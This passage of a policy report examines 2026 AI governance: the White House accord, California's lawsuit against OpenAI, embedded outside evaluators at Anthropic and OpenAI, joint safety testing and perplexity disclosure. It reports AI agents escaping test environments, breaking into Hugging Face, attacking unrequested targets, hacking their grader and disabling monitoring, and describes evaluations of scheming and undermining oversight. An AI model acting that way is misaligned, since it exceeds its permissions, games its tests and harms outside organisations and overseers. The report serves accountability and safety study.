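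In return, the government mostly promised to leave the companies alone. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

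Neither side gave up much that day. Trump had opposed new restrictions and supported data centres well before the meeting, so he probably would have done both without the accord. Many developers already had internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Illinois had passed a law on safety audits, and Congress was considering a bill with many of the same requirements. Even the board committee may not have been new for OpenAI, whose 2025 agreement with California's attorney general already required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cited Politico.

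Accepting an outside auditor is probably the most substantial concession, because an outsider may find something the company would prefer not to know. The audit's value depends on how much the auditor can see, and the accord lets each company decide that.

The accord originally had no dates. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

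| Date | Step | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces a task force, the Super Intelligence Force | 5 |
| By 15 October | The task force adopts its charter | 16 |
| 3 December | The companies agree to deadlines | 65 |
| 31 December | Each company is to have an internal team and have hired an outside auditor | 93 |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company is to have minimum internal standards, and aims to have a board committee meet to review compliance | 124 |

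*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported the adoption of the charter. The companies therefore had 93 days between signing and their first dated duties, but no deadline for more than two-thirds of that time. By comparison, the companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024 had about nine months, and several still missed the deadline.

The December terms are modest. A company must hire an auditor by 31 December, but there is no announced deadline for finishing an audit. It must also publish a timetable for its internal controls by then, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, but it doesn't yet need to have the controls in place. The auditor may start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Semafor reported that the companies and officials had not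 fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls would cover.

The companies agreed to coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, which xAI had still not joined in July. By early December all six were at the pledge stage. On 1 January, anyone will be able to check whether they have named their auditors. Finding out whether the controls work will take longer, and outsiders may have to rely on what the companies choose to release.

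### California's suit and the federal inquiry

California's dealings with OpenAI come closer to responsive regulation than anything in Washington. OpenAI badly wanted permission to restructure itself, and in 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared its plan after the company signed an agreement that included security commitments and that California could enforce.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued on 16 November. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, took the milder step of sending OpenAI a letter demanding transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

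Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. He calls this an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. His office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, it also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims.

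OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, told the affected organisations, and strengthened its safeguards.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should escalate when a firm abuses the regulator's trust. A firm can have a serious accident without abusing that trust, so the most important allegations are that OpenAI gave false assurances and obstructed the investigation. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is some defence against the charge of unusual recklessness, but not against the charge of misleading people.

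The suit could also discourage openness. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing bad news gives prosecutors evidence. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a hidden incident will come to light, and that the penalty would then be $100 million. Hiding it has an expected cost of $30 million, so Alder has a financial reason to report it only if the penalty after a voluntary report is lower than that. American aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintended mistakes. A state could do the same for developers that report AI incidents promptly and completely, and keep its heavier penalties for those that conceal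 them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which would mean the disclosure did not prompt it. An inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

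The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force. He is therefore helping to arrange voluntary cooperation with companies that his agency is investigating. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the same regulator to be able to persuade and punish, since the power to punish makes persuasion more effective. But this also lets the companies ask for leniency in return for taking part, and the public could not easily find out if they got it.

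An AI developer deals with many separate government authorities. Trump can tell the six companies to police themselves, but he can't promise that California, the European Commission or a private plaintiff will leave them alone. This lowers the value of anything the White House offers. It may also make companies more likely to keep their promises to the White House, because a state prosecutor could use a publicly broken promise against them.

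### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry, or part of it, getting regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. On this view, a large developer's call for regulation should not count as a concession, because the developer can easily afford the costs of regulation and is trying to impose them on smaller rivals.

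A large AI developer might support a regulation even if it made nobody safer, because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on compliance, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of it, and one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

Amodei replied a week after Sacks's accusation. He pointed out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He also noted that the California law Anthropic had supported was aimed at large developers. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, an exemption that a company trying to keep out small competitors would be unlikely to want.

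That answers the charge about start-ups well, but it answers the general suspicion less well, because a rule can also favour one large company over another, for example by requiring safeguards that one of them has already built. Developers also write detailed proposals for the rules that will govern them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its plan for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders. This is lobbying, but lobbyists can support good rules, and developers know things about their models that legislators need to learn.

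Some evidence would help to separate self-interest from concern about safety:

- **Costs.** A company that supports a rule which costs it more than its rivals, as a share of revenue, is probably not seeking an advantage through that rule.
- **Private lobbying.** If a company asks for strict audits in public and its lobbyists ask for weaker ones in private, its public position means little. Drafts, meeting records and proposed amendments would reveal this.
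- **Later behaviour.** A company that wanted the rule for safety should still support it when it delays one of the company's own products.
- **New competitors.** If fewer small developers enter the market after a rule takes effect, and investment hasn't fallen for other reasons, the rule may be protecting incumbents.

Evidence of this kind is too scarce to decide the question for any large developer. The Californian exemption is some evidence against the charge, and the secret framework of August 2026 is some evidence for it.

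Companies can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do nothing. Sacks welcomed the White House Accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Under the accord, developers choose their own auditors and set their own minimum standards. Anyone worried about capture should find this arrangement at least as troubling as a law that exempts small firms.

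Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the close, repeated contact which builds trust between a regulator and a firm also makes it easier for the firm to capture the regulator. They proposed giving a third party, such as a public-interest group, all the information the regulator has, a place in the negotiations, and the same right to take the firm to court. The 2023 commitments, the August framework and the accord gave no outside group a comparable role. If the six companies published their first auditors' reports in full, outsiders could at least judge whether the government had received anything of value for its restraint.

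## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories, 2026

Two signatories of the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised more than an outside audit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic said it would let evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. Few exchanges between AI developers have such clear dates. The evaluators have published many of the terms of their access, so outsiders can compare the promises with what followed.

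### From a break-in to a promise

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Anthropic had disclosed a similar but less severe failure, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into outside organisations' systems.

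OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate the attack. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* recounts that they had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The researchers praised the access they eventually got, but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected how they drafted and redacted their report.

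Outsiders who test models before release are often rushed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, agreed to spend five working days testing OpenAI's Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Such work often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted.

Amodei promised evaluators much more in his essay of 12 September, saying Anthropic would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods were producing AI that behaves as intended. Anthropic later explained that the team could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees.

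Amodei called placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. By pacing he means taking enough time to make AI models safe, not halting development. As in the models of pacing, an evaluator inside the company could let rivals learn of a secret training run sooner.

The idea comes partly from banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic uses this comparison but admits it is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. American bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but this does less harm than it might because their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Evaluators inside an AI company can't order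 changes and influence it mainly through what they publish, so the rules on publication matter more for them than for bank examiners.

### Who promised the same

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge with one of its own. Altman promised employee-like access on the day the essay appeared, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two companies also used similar language about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

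Other companies promised less. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. But he did not promise to let evaluators in. The testing body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed would not require anyone to work inside his company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought each company should simply not release a product it wasn't confident in.

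Google, Meta and xAI made a related promise 17 days after the essay, when they signed the White House accord and agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor who visits once a year and never sees a model in training. In early December, all three had still done no more than make the promise.

### What Anthropic did

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

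Accenture was an awkward choice, because it also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide noted that the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic would pay for the evaluation work directly, although it thought the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. NPR found that neither company's press release had addressed the possible conflict of interest.

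On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes three minimum conditions:

- No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

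Accenture seems to fail the second condition. It may still meet Anthropic's own test, which is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic. But an evaluator there who found a serious fault in Claude would make work harder for colleagues who sell services based on it, and the researchers' condition is meant to guard against that kind of pressure.

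METR is less exposed to commercial pressure, but it has ties of its own. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with such employees. It also gets free computing and access to unreleased models, which it said gave it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Because the field is so small, disclosing connections is more practical than banning them all.

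Anthropic and OpenAI tried to keep more control over publication than their September statements implied. As late as 5 October, they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position.

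Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Even if both replies are accurate, the companies and evaluators could still have negotiated hard over what counts as confidential, because a fact about how a company trains its model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

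On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The six evaluators have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive without revealing the redacted text.

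Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Excluding the architecture matters most for safety, since a model's design can affect how easy it is to monitor. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. METR has also separated this team from its other researchers, so that even those who work with Anthropic on different projects can't see the team's material.

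Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights than METR, which is in the third of three tiers the company is setting up. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's work was still at an early stage, with more limited access than METR's. Anthropic has therefore kept Amodei's promise with one evaluator, METR, while the firm it named first did not yet have the access it had described in September.

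In early November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new employee-like access, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the findings raised concern about how close leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors. The report suggests that an evaluator with this access can still publish findings that are uncomfortable for the developer. The timing doesn't prove that the report depended on the access, because METR had assessed Anthropic's models and risk reports before.

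### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a spokesperson said the three had broken company rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

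OpenAI disputed that characterisation. It said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them, and would announce details within weeks.

Both accounts could be true. An employee who told an evaluator about a problem with an unreleased model might be both helping with a safety assessment and breaking a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without knowing what the three sent and to whom. The dispute also came at a bad time, because OpenAI had promised evaluators employee-like access a month earlier but was still working out the contracts, which could have specified what employees were free to discuss.

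Employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An engineer may know immediately that a list of documents is incomplete, which an evaluator could miss even after reading every document on it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. The assessors were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

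Apollo and Transluce have been the most open about their terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models secretly work against their developer | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults |
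| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | With people OpenAI has authorised | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legal material, architecture | Agreed models and periods; OpenAI can withhold more | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Own report, but no results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |

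Six Apollo researchers will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training gave them no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it during OpenAI's internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

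Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake presented as fact. It also gives the company advance notice of what its employees have said, which may discourage them from raising anything sensitive.

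Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its pilot. From early December, Transluce staff were to work at OpenAI with access to a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to the reasoning those models write out before they answer. OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

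The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a company may use a model internally for months before anyone else can. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them, but the public and OpenAI's rivals won't.

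OpenAI also gave METR a narrower assignment than Anthropic did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also tentatively agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the assignment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

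Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence. But advising OpenAI's engineers does little to help outsiders check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

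### How much of the promise OpenAI kept

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily and the assessors were credible, but he concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, which staff use to message each other.

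People often discuss problems in internal messages before anyone writes a formal report, so an assessor who can't read those messages depends on employees and managers to mention the problems. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about the company may well decide not to contact them.

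OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and help develop good practice. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

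The field had no settled standards, as Anthropic had said in September. That reasonably explains starting with short pilots, especially when companies and evaluators are still learning how to protect secrets. It doesn't explain the gap between the pilots and Altman's pledge, because "employee-like" is itself a rough standard. Evaluators had also published their own minimum conditions two months before the agreements, and METR had set out its proposals on 14 October. By then Anthropic had shown that a developer could agree to something close to them.

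Including Anthropic's other evaluators makes the comparison fairer to OpenAI. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models, whereas SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI also signed up four assessors at once. But none of the four has what METR has at Anthropic, and several narrow assessments don't make a broad one if they all leave out the same things.

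Evaluators need a broad view of a company to verify a pacing promise. Suppose Birch let one assessor study its largest training run and another review its safety tests. Both could do their jobs well without noticing that Birch had started a second run in a different building. Alder would learn something useful about how Birch makes its models, but not whether Birch had slowed down. OpenAI's first agreements have the same weakness. Of the tasks Amodei gave evaluators, they cover much of the third, assessing models and training, but only part of finding incidents and very little of checking that the company keeps its commitments.

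Some of the access was not new either. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers in an exercise early that year had already shared their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning and a wide range of non-public information. OpenAI's agreements add more time on site, training records and more detailed questions. This is a real change, but a smaller one than Altman suggested.

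Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that only a law requiring evaluations and specifying how extensive they should be would change this. The autumn's negotiations partly support his view, since each company decided whom to invite and on what terms. But evaluators had some influence, because a developer that wants to be believed needs a credible evaluator and there are only a few. More than 200 researchers eventually signed the open letter, and Anthropic dropped its demand for strict editorial control over METR.

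### Timing and causes

| Date | Step | Days since Amodei's essay | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Altman promises employee-like access | 0 | Pledge |
| 29 September | Google, Meta and xAI promise an outside auditor or evaluator | 17 | Weaker pledge |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR's access has begun | 33 | Anthropic's own act |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four agreements | 65 | Signed terms |
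| Early December | Transluce's pilot due to start | About 80 | Partial act |

The 65 days run from Anthropic's promise to OpenAI's contracts. Anthropic began keeping its promise after 33 days, about a month ahead of OpenAI. Later accounts can easily get this order wrong. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* credited Anthropic with the idea but suggested that OpenAI acted on it first.

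A promise to admit outside evaluators is unusually easy for outsiders to check, because the evaluators know whether they have been let in and can say so. If Birch instead promised to postpone a training run, someone would have to investigate whether it had. Apollo and Transluce both insisted on being able to describe the limits of their access, which is how the public learned within a day that OpenAI had only partly matched the concession.

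OpenAI had several reasons to act besides Anthropic's example. The attack on Hugging Face was its own failure, and it had already let METR and Redwood investigate before Amodei published his essay. When it announced the four agreements, it linked them to the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in treating the link as an admission that political pressure forced it to act.

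California's lawsuit can't have prompted the contracts, although the state sued on the day OpenAI made its announcement. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts, and Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November. The state's investigation and its September subpoena came early enough to have had some effect.

The best evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic is that Altman didn't promise employee-like access until the day Amodei did, more than seven weeks after OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic's move probably determined the date and wording of Altman's pledge. Whether it also determined the agreements is much less clear, because they fit the accord's loose requirement for an outside evaluator better than they fit the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't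 settled the details.

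## Joint testing, shared information and competition law

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a year before they promised to admit outside evaluators. In early summer 2025, each agreed to run its own safety tests on models the other had already released. They published their results on the same day, 27 August 2025, so neither had to publish first and trust the other to do the same.

### What the two companies found

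OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company tested the other's unreleased models.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were at least as good as OpenAI's own models at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming against developers or users.

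In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's side of the exercise. They tested models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine oversight. They judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially at refusing to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

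Both companies published some results that favoured their rival, which makes the reports more believable, but the scores are still a poor basis for ranking the models. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed to defeat particular OpenAI models, which gave Claude an advantage.

The exchange required little of either company, since both already sold access to these models. It also didn't end their rivalry. In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic would still allow access for safety testing.

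The 2025 exchange seems to have had no second round by early December 2026, and no other developer seems to have joined it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. That would be a larger concession than the 2025 exchange, because a rival would learn what a company was about to sell.

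### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more regular channel. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, about 20 months after the Forum began. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what the agreement should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

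The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information the agreement covers. Members can tell each other about weaknesses in their models, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as a group trying to break in; and dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks. The published list doesn't include training schedules, release dates or spending on safety. A rival would need some of that information to check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

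The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gives no figures showing how often this happens or which companies contribute. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how it is enforced.

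The most specific reported use of the channel dates from April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared methods for detecting Chinese developers who were copying their models by collecting the models' answers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Frontier Model Forum*, a business article. This shows that companies can share sensitive information through the channel, but all three had a commercial interest in stopping the copying. A company has less reason to report a failure that embarrasses only itself. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share.

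### OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published information that developers usually keep even from the Forum's other members. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, contains a record of how well OpenAI's models predict text. Pachocki wanted developers to use this measure to compare their models and agree on limits.

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root, 1/4, is the typical probability of a correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this probability, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better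 model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, for which lower is better. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

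Pachocki acknowledged that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. They also show where its progress came from. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the improvement in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training. After GPT-5.2, prediction began to improve quickly again. Rivals could use this information to decide how to allocate their own computing power, and OpenAI can't make it secret again.

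The scores are hard to compare across companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total logarithmic error of 80. If one company splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their models will have errors per token of 0.80 and 1.00, and the second will look much worse. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still have to use the same file.

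OpenAI's test file is a snapshot of its own private code. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to that code, and a model trained mostly on other kinds of text might score badly on the test. The score also leaves out the gains that models make by reasoning before they answer. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reported that Pachocki himself listed this weakness. A limit based on perplexity alone would let developers make their models much more capable by other means.

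Microsoft responded the same day. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said its MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft went beyond endorsement by disclosing a result, but it only partly matched OpenAI's disclosure, since it released one flattering number and OpenAI had published several years of results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Suleyman also cautioned that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

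Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He wrote that Anthropic preferred to measure what models can do but had not named an alternative metric. According to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic had also kept its assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms out of the public version of METR's November report. OpenAI had clearly disclosed more of this kind of information.

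### A standards body that had not opened

A shared standards body could choose one measure and apply it to every company. Demis Hassabis proposed such a body on 14 July 2026, modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency supervises it.

Under the U.S.-led global AI watchdog proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the tests revealed major risks, the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). Hassabis wanted it to start work "before year-end".

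Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea. Supporters may have had different plans in mind. Two days after the proposal, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from the start, while Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

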